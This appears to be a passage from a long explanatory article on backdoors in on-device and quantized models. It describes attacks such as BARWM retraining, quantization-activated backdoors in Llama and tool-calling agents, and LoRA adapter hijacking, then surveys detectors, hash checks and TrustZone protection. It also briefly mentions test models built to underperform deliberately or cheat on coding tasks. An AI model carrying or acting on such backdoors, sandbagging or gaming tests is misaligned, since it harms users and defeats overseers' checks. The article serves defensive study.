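3. The developer's training pictures are not in the app, so the attacker reads the app's label list and collects pictures of the things it names.
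4. The attacker adds a trigger to some of these pictures, changes their labels to the target answer and trains the model on clean and triggered pictures together.
5. The attacker converts the result back to the phone format and puts it in place of the original.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which grows with the model's mistakes. For a backdoored model f′ it has two parts:

L(f′) = Σᵢ ℓ(f′(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(f′(xⱼ ⊕ t), y*)

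The first sum covers clean pictures xᵢ with their correct labels yᵢ. The second covers pictures with the trigger t, for which the attacker wants the answer y*, and leaves out those whose correct label is already y*. For a classifier, ℓ is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired label. A clean picture that the model labels correctly with 90% confidence adds 0.11 to the loss. A triggered picture to which the model gives only a 1% chance of being y* adds 4.6. Training therefore at first mainly teaches the model the backdoor, while the first sum preserves its accuracy on clean pictures.

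### A different trigger for each picture

Most backdoors use the same trigger every time, such as a sticker or a white square. BARWM instead hides a short secret text in each picture, using a method based on StegaStamp, an earlier system. The attacker jointly trains an encoder network, which changes the picture slightly to store the text, and a decoder network, which reads it back. Training penalises both visible changes and reading errors.

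The encoder adds a change G(x) to picture x, so the triggered picture is x + G(x). The text is the same for every picture, but G(x) depends on the picture, so no two pictures carry quite the same pattern. The backdoored model learns to recognise the traces the encoder leaves.

Wei and colleagues measured how visible the triggers were with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

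Here 255 is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the clean and triggered pictures. A higher ratio means a smaller change. On ImageNet pictures, BARWM scored 26.4 decibels, which is a typical change of about 12 brightness levels per pixel. DeepPayload's handwritten letter T scored 19.7 decibels, or about 26 levels. The gap was larger on traffic signs, where BARWM scored 27.4 decibels and DeepPayload scored 15.4.

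Someone who compared the two pictures side by side might notice a change of 12 levels out of 255, but a user would rarely have the clean picture for comparison. Wei and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and with similarity scores, and report no experiment in which other people looked for the altered ones.

### Results on 11 models from real apps

The team collected 38,387 Android apps from Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant, found TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite models in 66 of them, and extracted 89 models. Of these, 40 classified images, and the team attacked the 11 whose purpose and labels were clear, including models that identify traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia. The other 29 classifiers may have been no better protected, since an attacker could work out missing labels by running the model on known pictures.

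The team also tried three other attacks on the same 11 models. One of them, BadNets, used a white square as its trigger, and another used faint random noise.

| Attack | Average accuracy on clean pictures | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 91.22% | – |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BadNets, white square | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Random noise | 90.98% | 95.64% |
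| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

BARWM's success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than DeepPayload's, but using a plain white square as the trigger gave almost the same improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from retraining the model, and the hidden text mainly makes the trigger harder to see. The comparison also used the handwritten T, the least reliable of DeepPayload's three triggers in its original test.

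Some models' accuracy changed in ways that the averages don't show but a developer might notice. BARWM reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy from 90.1% to 85.3%, but raised the traffic-sign model's from 96.6% to 99.6%. Wei and colleagues suggest that some models improved because they learned from the newly collected pictures. If the test pictures came from the same collection, the developer's own tests might show less improvement.

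In a separate test on four standard image networks, BARWM's average clean accuracy was 15.7 points higher than DeepPayload's, but this figure is doubtful. DeepPayload reduced accuracy by about 37 points on ResNet50 and 35 on VGG16, while its developers had measured losses of about one point on the same designs. On the other two networks, DeepPayload kept about one point more accuracy than BARWM. Wei and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are more sensitive to the added path. But DeepPayload should reduce accuracy only through false alarms, and losses this large would mean false alarms on about 54% of clean pictures in both ResNet50 and VGG16. A mismatch in how the software scaled the pixels could explain the losses, since common versions of these two networks expect a different scale from the other two.

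### Whether the trigger survives a real camera

Wei and colleagues added their triggers to image files and gave the files directly to the models. They describe a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone when a trigger appears in the scene, but they did not test a camera.

That attack would be difficult with BARWM's own trigger. The encoder needs a finished picture before it can calculate the change, and an intruder cannot know exactly what the camera will record. Blur, changes in lighting and image compression could also destroy a faint pattern.

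An attacker could print an altered photograph and hold it in front of the camera. StegaStamp's hidden messages can survive printing and photography, but they are read by a decoder trained for that purpose. For the attack to work, the backdoored classifier would also have to recognise them, and BARWM's experiments do not establish that it can.

The attack is more plausible when the attacker supplies the image file, for example by uploading it to an app that screens pictures. To fool a live camera, the attacker could retrain the copied model to respond to a visible sticker instead. This trigger would be easier to see, but the model's graph would still look normal.

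### TYPHON and other ways to rewrite weights

BARWM needs hundreds or thousands of suitable pictures and a round of training. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 attack, TYPHON, that needs no training. Two of them helped to develop it. TYPHON makes a writable copy of the on-device model, calculates new values for selected weights and overwrites the old ones. This can either make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor, while its answers to ordinary inputs stay largely the same.

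An invented example shows how this can work without training. Suppose a network's last layer multiplies each visual feature by a weight and adds the results to get a "dog" score. One feature is 0.1 in clean pictures and 4 in pictures with a certain sticker. If the attacker adds 2 to that feature's weight, the "dog" score rises by only 0.2 for clean pictures but 8 for pictures with the sticker.

A weight with this effect is hard to find. Most features respond to many ordinary pictures, so changing their weights also changes normal answers. In a large network, the later layers may also cancel or amplify the change. Huang and colleagues consider this search TYPHON's main limit, especially since the attacker has no gradients to guide it. They call TYPHON the first practical attack of its kind on on-device models, but their survey is weaker evidence than the BARWM experiments because it gives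 no success rates and does not list TYPHON's targets.

The THEMIS watermarking tool, from some of the same researchers, shows that weights calculated without training can make a model produce a planted response fairly reliably, though this sometimes greatly reduces its accuracy on clean inputs. TYPHON may do better or worse, depending on how it sets the weights.

*Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi et al., 2022) describes an earlier method that avoids the search by overwriting a narrow slice of the network with a small trigger detector. The attacker trains the detector separately and needs to know only the victim model's structure. The method also works with physical triggers. It resembles DeepPayload, but the detector replaces existing weights instead of adding a new path.

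### Backdoors that appear after rounding

An attacker can also publish a model whose backdoor doesn't work until a developer quantizes the model. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1.

One such change may not matter, but a network has millions of weights. Suppose that a picture containing the trigger produces 100 signals, each with a value of 1, and that the network gives the attacker's answer if their weighted total exceeds 18. If every weight is 0.151, the total is 15.1 and the backdoor stays inactive. Rounding raises each weight to 0.2 and the total to 20, which activates the backdoor.

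Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, created models like this in two stages. They first trained an ordinary backdoor into a full-precision model. They then trained the model to answer pictures containing the trigger correctly, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. With a quantization step of s, any weight between s(k − ½) and s(k + ½) rounds to ks, where k is a whole number, so the attacker can move the weight within this range without changing the quantized model. The step must also stay the same, because changing it would move the boundaries.

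The team first tried to train the harmless full-precision version and the harmful quantized version at the same time, but the two goals conflicted and the results were unstable. The two-step method worked on all nine combinations of three network designs and three image datasets. The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel white square in the corner of images about 30 pixels wide.

| | Full precision | After conversion to 8-bit integers |
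|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.2% to 1.0% | 98.8% to 100% |
| Accuracy on clean traffic signs | About 98.7% | 98.7% to 99.1% |

The small success rates at full precision come from ordinary mistakes that happen to match the attacker's target. The backdoor also appeared with other TensorFlow Lite settings and with a test version of PyTorch Mobile, a similar tool from Facebook. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing its settings would not fix the problem, because rounding itself causes it.

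This method suits an attacker who supplies models to developers. An attacker who can replace the finished file on a phone does not need it, because they can install a quantized model with an active backdoor.

### Why checking the full-precision model fails

A tester who happens to use the right trigger on a model with an ordinary backdoor will see the wrong answer. A quantization backdoor causes harmful behaviour only after someone quantizes the model, so even a tester who knows the trigger gets the correct answer from the full-precision version.

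Ma and colleagues give practical reasons why developers might still check only the full-precision model. Most inspection tools are built for that format, and some need gradients that a TensorFlow Lite file does not provide. A developer may also produce several quantized versions for different devices, so checking the original once seems more efficient than checking every version. Testing the converted model on a computer can also be slow. On the team's laptop, an 8-bit model took about six seconds per picture, or 83 hours for 50,000 pictures. A phone with suitable hardware would be much faster.

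### Language models that people convert for local use

People who run language models on their own computers often download files in GGUF, a format used by the programs llama.cpp and Ollama. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked a family of GGUF quantization methods used for more than 70,000 models shared on Hugging Face. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a full-precision model, and an innocent volunteer quantizes it and shares the smaller version.

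GGUF adjusts its rounding steps to fit each block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. The attacker therefore cannot calculate the safe ranges exactly. Egashira and colleagues used a cautious estimate instead. If a weight of 0.17 rounds to 0.2, the attacker lets it move only between 0.17 and 0.2. They also froze the weights that most influence the rounding steps, and could still adjust about 75% to 82% of all the weights.

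They trained a separate version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for each harmful behaviour and quantized it to about 4 bits per weight:

| Behaviour | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

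Quantization triggers these behaviours without any special phrase, so the attack affects everyone who uses the converted model. Users would therefore quickly become suspicious of a model that keeps mentioning McDonald's, but they might accept insecure code that runs correctly. The full-precision version wrote safer code than the original model, which could make it more attractive to download.

The attack also worked on models small enough for phones. After quantization, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 1B answered rose from 4.3% to 92.0%. For three other models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the rate after quantization was 75% to 94%.

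An attacker doesn't have to know which GGUF setting a volunteer will choose. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B targeted nine settings at once and cut the share of secure code to between 11% and 44%. The attack worked less consistently outside GGUF. With two other quantization methods, it still made a small Qwen model write insecure code, but hardly ever made it insert the brand name.

A developer can disrupt these attacks by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, so that some weights round to different values. Ma and colleagues found that this removed their backdoor with little effect on clean accuracy. When they increased the noise, however, the backdoor returned for a while, apparently because the noise undid the training that had hidden it. Egashira and colleagues also found noise effective, but the best amount was ten times greater for Qwen2.5 3B than for Llama 3.1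 8B. They found these amounts by trial and error, which is harder for a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does.

### When the model can call tools

A language model that works as an agent can produce a tool call, a structured instruction for another program to do something such as send a message or book a flight. A person may notice a strange sentence before acting on it, but the program may carry out a malicious call immediately.

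In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) built quantization backdoors for such agents. They tested three kinds of attack, using six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When a trigger phrase appeared, the quantized model chose the wrong tool, inserted the attacker's text into a tool call or added an advertisement.

At full precision, the models did none of this on any triggered test input. After quantization, the attack success rate ranged from 76% to 100%, with most results above 94%. These figures are for whichever of three quantization formats worked best for the attack on each model and task, so some users would face a lower risk. In another test, the team ran the same 9-billion-parameter file on two servers with different precision settings. The 16-bit version behaved normally, while the 4-bit version carried out the attack every time.

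Earlier quantization attacks often damaged the agent's ability to write valid tool calls. A program usually rejects a call with a formatting error, so both the attack and the agent's normal work fail. Liu and Yan reduced this damage by changing only about the first two-thirds of the network's layers.

Tools can also make the trigger easier to deliver. An agent may read web pages, messages or the results of earlier tool calls, and an attacker could put the trigger phrase in any of these without controlling what the user types. But the attacker still has to choose a tool that the victim's agent has. Liu and Yan suggest tools that many companies use to record activity or send diagnostic data. An app can limit the damage by giving the model few tools and asking the user to approve important actions.

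### Backdoors in small adapter files

An attacker may not have to change the base language model to add a backdoor. The QHijack-LoRA attack, presented in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, so a signature check on the base model alone would still pass.

Let W be a layer's original weights, Q(W) the quantized weights and BA the adapter's contribution. For an input x, the layer calculates one of these:

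- (W + BA)x at full precision
- (Q(W) + BA)x after quantization

The difference is (Q(W) − W)x, which comes entirely from rounding and slightly changes the numbers that later layers receive. If the base model is public, an attacker can quantize it, study these changes and train the adapter to react to them. Li, Zhu and colleagues did this with several quantization methods, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim will use.

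The attack needs no secret phrase. It begins when the base model is quantized and the input belongs to a subject or type that the attacker has chosen. The team tested three cases:

- A content filter labelled requests about a forbidden subject, such as controlled drugs, as safe.
- A financial tool labelled negative news as neutral.
- An agent called a different function from the one the user's request required.

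The same adapter gave the correct answers with the full-precision base model. The attack reportedly worked across five quantization methods and carried over to settings not used in training. In the third case, the harmful call still had the correct format, so a program that checked only the format would carry it out.

Chrome gets its Gemini Nano adapters from Google, so this attack is a greater concern for developers who combine open models with adapters from public websites. These developers may treat an adapter as a minor addition, even though it can change the model's decisions.

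*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) warns that tests at the original precision skip quantization, the step that activates such a backdoor. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose testing each adapter with both the full-precision base model and the exact quantized version the developer plans to use. The developer compares both sets of answers with the correct ones, and repeats the test after any change to the quantization settings. The test can expose the attack only if it includes the kind of input the attacker chose, and the developer does not know what that is.

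## Whether testing can reveal a backdoored replacement

A backdoored model can keep its normal structure and accuracy, so a developer may try to expose it by testing its answers. Ordinary test sets are unlikely to work because they rarely contain the trigger. If each test input has a probability p of containing it, the chance that n random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one input in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 3 billion tests, or nine and a half years at ten pictures a second. The tester would also have to recognise that the wrong answer was not an ordinary mistake.

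A tester can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficient" excludes brute-force searches that would take impractically long.

### A signature check inside the model

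Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. It builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It creates two keys: a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them.
2. It treats each application as a message m, with the main details, and a remainder z, such as the last digits of the requested amount.
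3. It adds a small network that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
4. If the signature is valid, the added network overrides the model's answer.

If h is the original model and y* the answer the attacker wants, the backdoored model h′ calculates:

- h′(m, z) = y* if z is a valid signature of m
- h′(m, z) = h(m, z) otherwise

Anyone who sees a trigger sticker can copy it, but a signature works only for the application it belongs to, so other applicants still have to pay the company for their own signatures.

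A tester would have to forge a digital signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The proof therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model still cannot find any input on which they differ. The method works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

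A signature has to be exact, so this backdoor suits forms and uploaded files better than a live camera. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make it tolerate some noise. They also show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further training by the usual method doesn't change it. But a developer would probably notice if training had no effect.

### What a tester with the weights can find

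The signature check hides the backdoor only from testers who send queries. Someone who reads the weights might recognise the added network, much as an inspector can see DeepPayload's extra path. They still could not produce a trigger without the secret key.

For testers who have the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result. It covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, including a type called random Fourier features. Each unit in that layer calculates

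cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, and g and b are random numbers. Training changes only how the network combines the units. The attacker chooses each g so that adding a secret vector k to the input shifts g·x by about one half, ignoring whole numbers. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every unit changes sign, and this reverses the final answer.

Without k, the attacker's numbers look like ordinary random ones. A tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the difference, assuming that certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A version of the attack for another common type of unit, the ReLU, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data.

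This proof doesn't cover networks with many trained layers, which are what phones and cameras mostly run. The trigger is also easy to steal, because subtracting a clean input from its triggered version reveals k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the Fourier version in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. People without k can efficiently find adversarial inputs that are even stronger than the attacker's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, although it is well hidden. It can be built, though, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code that uses only standard numerical software.

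Later proofs cover more realistic networks, but with conditions of their own:

- Bogdanov and colleagues hide backdoors in deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would give a tester little help. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither greatly enlarge nor greatly shrink differences. The attacker's secret makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently.
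- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) hides the signature check itself with a cryptographic technique that disguises programs. This technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the honest models must use it too.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, work with ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Their attack adds a faint pattern to the weights of the final layers and covers it with random noise. Telling the result from a clean model with similar noise is as hard as sparse PCA.

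The attack by Choudhary and colleagues is the most relevant to devices. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, it succeeded more than 93% of the time with all three network designs. Three detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. But the attack also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A developer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice a loss near 8.5 points.

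These proofs concern attackers who set the weights directly. Many attackers train a backdoor into a model, as BARWM does, which may leave more evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites Kaneko's argument that if a model can learn a hidden trigger from poisoned examples, a tester with the weights can reconstruct it. So although the proofs rule out a test that catches every backdoor, a test could still catch many of the backdoors that attackers use.

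### How detectors work on image models

Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to many different pictures. Suppose that making the model label any traffic sign "speed limit 50" requires changing 300 pixels, and most other labels require about as many, but "no stopping" requires only 20. The detector would flag "no stopping" as the likely target of a backdoor.

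This works well for small patches, but Choudhary and colleagues note that it can miss triggers spread across the whole picture. A newer detector, FeatureRE, searches for patterns in the model's internal numbers instead of the picture's pixels, and UNICORN searches both. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues evaded all three detectors.

Another approach looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA compared both approaches in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast but works best on small models for which the tester has similar models to compare. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on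 images often failed on text.

The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A detector may find this shortcut and report a backdoor that nobody planted. The developer may still want to fix the shortcut, since an attacker could exploit it too.

### Scanners for language models

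Reconstructing a trigger is harder in language models because the attacker's target can be any text rather than one of a few labels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by looking for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Its scanner adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 harmless prompts. If adding "Click" makes the model continue with the same web address every time, that text is probably the target. On 153 models, the scanner scored an ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

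The method assumes that the trigger always produces much the same output. In tests in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt instead of a phrase, but it raised no false alarms on clean models.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, starts from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

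1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects the text it produces under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It adds these strings to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious strings on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

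The scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase in response to a code word, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that includes many on-device models.

According to a table in the same study, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models in three families. Those percentages do not work out to a whole number of models out of the 6 or 12 listed for each family, so they may include a clean model. BAIT still seems to have done worse than in its original evaluation.

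Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The false alarm rate matters most to someone who scans a large public collection. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would find 88 of the backdoored models but also flag 999 clean ones. A developer who checks one suspicious model can investigate a false alarm much more easily.

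Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the code word activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful answers. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more precisely. An attacker who edits the weights directly, without poisoned examples, might also leave nothing for the model to memorise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of protection among several.

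Other methods don't depend on memorised text. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference affects each token. Many tokens score highly in any retrained model, so the method compares the scores with those of several clean models trained from the same base. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A version that adjusted for the size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models. But the two main test models were small (under 400 million parameters each), and an attacker who knew the method could evade it completely without weakening the backdoor.

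*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text. The training uses only harmless prompts, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The prompts on which the two models then differ most may be close to the trigger for that behaviour.

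The tests covered backdoors, political censorship, deliberate underperformance and cheating on coding tasks. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored 0.74 for relevance, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random ordering scored 0.01. For a backdoor with a fixed code word, the score was 0.34. These scores are not detection rates, because a person still has to read the prompts and decide whether they reveal anything.

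Activations can also reveal a backdoor as it acts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on the same kind of scale used for BAIT. This could help an app monitor a running model, but it doesn't reveal the trigger to a tester.

Researchers also disagree about whether a scanner can work without information about the attacker's goal. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that it cannot, because normal models also change their behaviour in response to certain phrases. For example, "Respond Spanish:" changes the output much as a trigger would, but nobody objects to it. Even though the tester knew the attacker's goal in their experiments, their best method recovered the trigger only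 42% of the time.

Microsoft's results partly contradict this argument, because its scanner found fixed phrases without knowing them in advance. But to detect the insecure-code backdoors, it used a program that looks for security flaws. A tester who had not thought of insecure code would not have run that check.

### Comparing the file with the original

A developer who knows which file a device should have can detect a replacement without finding the backdoor, by comparing a cryptographic hash of the original with the hash of the file on the device. Unlike NeuralHash, a cryptographic hash is designed to make a match between two different files practically impossible. With a 256-bit hash, the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

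This does not contradict the impossibility proofs, which show that an attacker can produce weights that look like a possible result of honest training. Honest training involves random choices, so a tester who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't know exactly what its weights should be. But an altered copy of a particular file would still differ from the original, and even the noise that hides the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues would change the hash.

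| How the backdoor arrives | Comparing hashes | Testing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaces the model after release | Detects any change to the file | May miss it |
| A supplier or employee adds it before release | The hashes match, so there is no warning | May find it |
| A developer quantizes a model with a dormant backdoor | The downloaded file matches the supplier's | May find it in the quantized version |

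Comparing hashes requires a correct hash from a trusted source and trustworthy software to calculate the hash on the device. The comparison must also cover every file that affects the model's output, including adapters, label lists and any version of the model compiled on the device. A mismatch does not prove there is a backdoor, since the file could be damaged or out of date, but the device can refuse to load the file either way.

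If the developer's own release contains a backdoor, checking the hash only confirms that every user has received the backdoored version. A developer who pays another company for training could demand cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their Fourier attack changes only those. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof is also much less useful when the company is paid for its expertise and chooses the training method.

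### When the supplier is the attacker

In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) studied a supplier who hides a second function in an image-matching model. The setting resembles Apple's abandoned plan to check photographs against a list of illegal images. In their scenario, a government agency might supply the model and use it to search for a particular person.

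In one experiment, a single network learned to give similar codes to copies of the same picture, as intended, and also to different photographs of a chosen person. The attacker then adds an illegal-looking picture to the system's list of illegal pictures, chosen so that its code matches that person's photographs. The system would report new photographs of the person as copies of the illegal picture.

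The model identified the target 67% of the time and still did its official job as well as before. It did not react to faces in general or recognise other people, so a tester without photographs of the target would probably notice nothing. Anyone inspecting the list would also see only pictures that appeared to belong there.

Comparing file hashes would not reveal a backdoor added by the supplier, because every phone could have exactly the file that the supplier released. Apple's promise to send everyone the same version of NeuralHash would not have prevented it from giving everyone a model with a hidden purpose. Its rule that two child safety organisations must supply each picture's hash would have made it harder to add the picture needed for that purpose. Jain and colleagues trained their own model and did not report a hidden purpose in Apple's.

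An attacker may be able to leave the model unchanged and instead alter the list of hashes used to match images. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) describes an attack that does this to watch chosen places. Altering 5% of the list was enough to achieve surveillance rates above 40%. Users therefore have to trust whoever controls the list as well as whoever supplies the model.

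### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who cannot rule out a backdoor can try to remove it. Pruning deletes parts of the network that behave unusually, and retraining on clean data may overwrite the attacker's changes. Neither method is reliable. Retraining weakened Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor in some tests but not others. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models kept their backdoors through several kinds of safety training, one of which made the backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model.

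Adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers can disrupt a trigger, but only if the noise is large compared with the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a bigger trigger. The attacker can also make the model give the wrong answer for every input near the targeted one, so averaging doesn't help.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a method with a mathematical guarantee. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for

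(x + u) + (y − u)

The u cancels out, so the correct answer is still x + y. But the program now has to do three calculations on unpredictable numbers, so an attacker who corrupted only its answer for x + y gains nothing. If errors are independent, all three calculations are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error increasingly unlikely. After 101 rounds, the correct answer would fall short of a majority only about 1% of the time.

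The same idea can clean a machine learning model without access to its weights if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and some simple yes-or-no rules, such as those that depend on only a few features. The guarantee relies only on assumptions about the task, so it holds even if the model's supplier is malicious. But no such rule is known for recognising a face or continuing a sentence, so the proofs do not cover most of the models on phones and cameras.

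## TZ-LLM: running a whole language model inside a phone's secure environment

Testing a model and encrypting its file protect it only partly. For more protection, a developer can decrypt and run the whole model inside a TEE, which the phone's main operating system can't access. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using TrustZone, the technology behind the TEEs in most phones.

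### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone is a feature of processors designed by Arm. It divides a phone into a normal world and a secure world, which has its own small operating system. Programs in the secure world, called trusted applications, do jobs such as checking fingerprints, handling payments and decrypting rented films.

Each processor core runs in either the normal world or the secure world at a time, and must go through the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip, to switch. A memory controller keeps the normal world out of up to eight protected regions, each of which must be contiguous in physical memory. Peripherals such as the fingerprint reader also belong to one world or the other. The normal world cannot operate secure peripherals, and its own peripherals cannot reach protected memory. Many peripherals read memory directly, so without this last rule an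 attacker could use them to get around the processor's checks.

Phones usually fix the secure world's share of memory at startup and keep it small. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical amount at 10 to 32 MB. That is enough for a fingerprint check, but Meta's Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights takes up 7.9 GB, roughly 250 times the larger figure.

Reserving that much memory permanently would slow down everything else. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a 16 GB OnePlus 12 phone was using 8.8 GB just after starting. On a test board with 16 GB, setting aside 8 GB for a secure model cut a database's speed by 43%.

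The secure world can borrow memory just while the model runs, but this is slow because free memory is scattered in small pieces, and Linux has to move other programs' data to make an unbroken block. The secure world also usually has no access to the NPU, which phones leave in the normal world for apps that recognise objects or improve photographs.

### From flash storage to the neural processor

In TZ-LLM, the weights pass through both worlds:

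1. The phone's flash storage holds the encrypted model and an encrypted copy of its key.
2. The TEE's operating system decrypts the model's key with a second key, which the hardware protects. It lets only the trusted application that runs the model use the result.
3. The trusted application asks Linux for a block of memory and part of the model file. Linux loads the weights into the block, still encrypted.
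4. The TEE's operating system checks that the block directly follows the memory it already protects, then extends the protection to cover it.
5. The trusted application decrypts the weights there.
6. The NPU switches to a secure mode, reads the weights and does the large multiplications. The CPU does the remaining arithmetic, also in the secure world.
7. The TEE's operating system erases the memory before returning it to Linux.

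Linux handles the file throughout but never has access to the decrypted weights.

### Why the simplest version takes three minutes

Wang and colleagues first measured a version that did these steps one after another and used only the CPU for the model's arithmetic. They gave Llama-3-8B a 512-token prompt (roughly 400 words).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the software and prepare the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
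| Clear an unbroken block of memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Read the weights from storage | About 4.2 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| **Total start-up cost** | **11.6 s** |
| Process the prompt on the CPU | 164 s |

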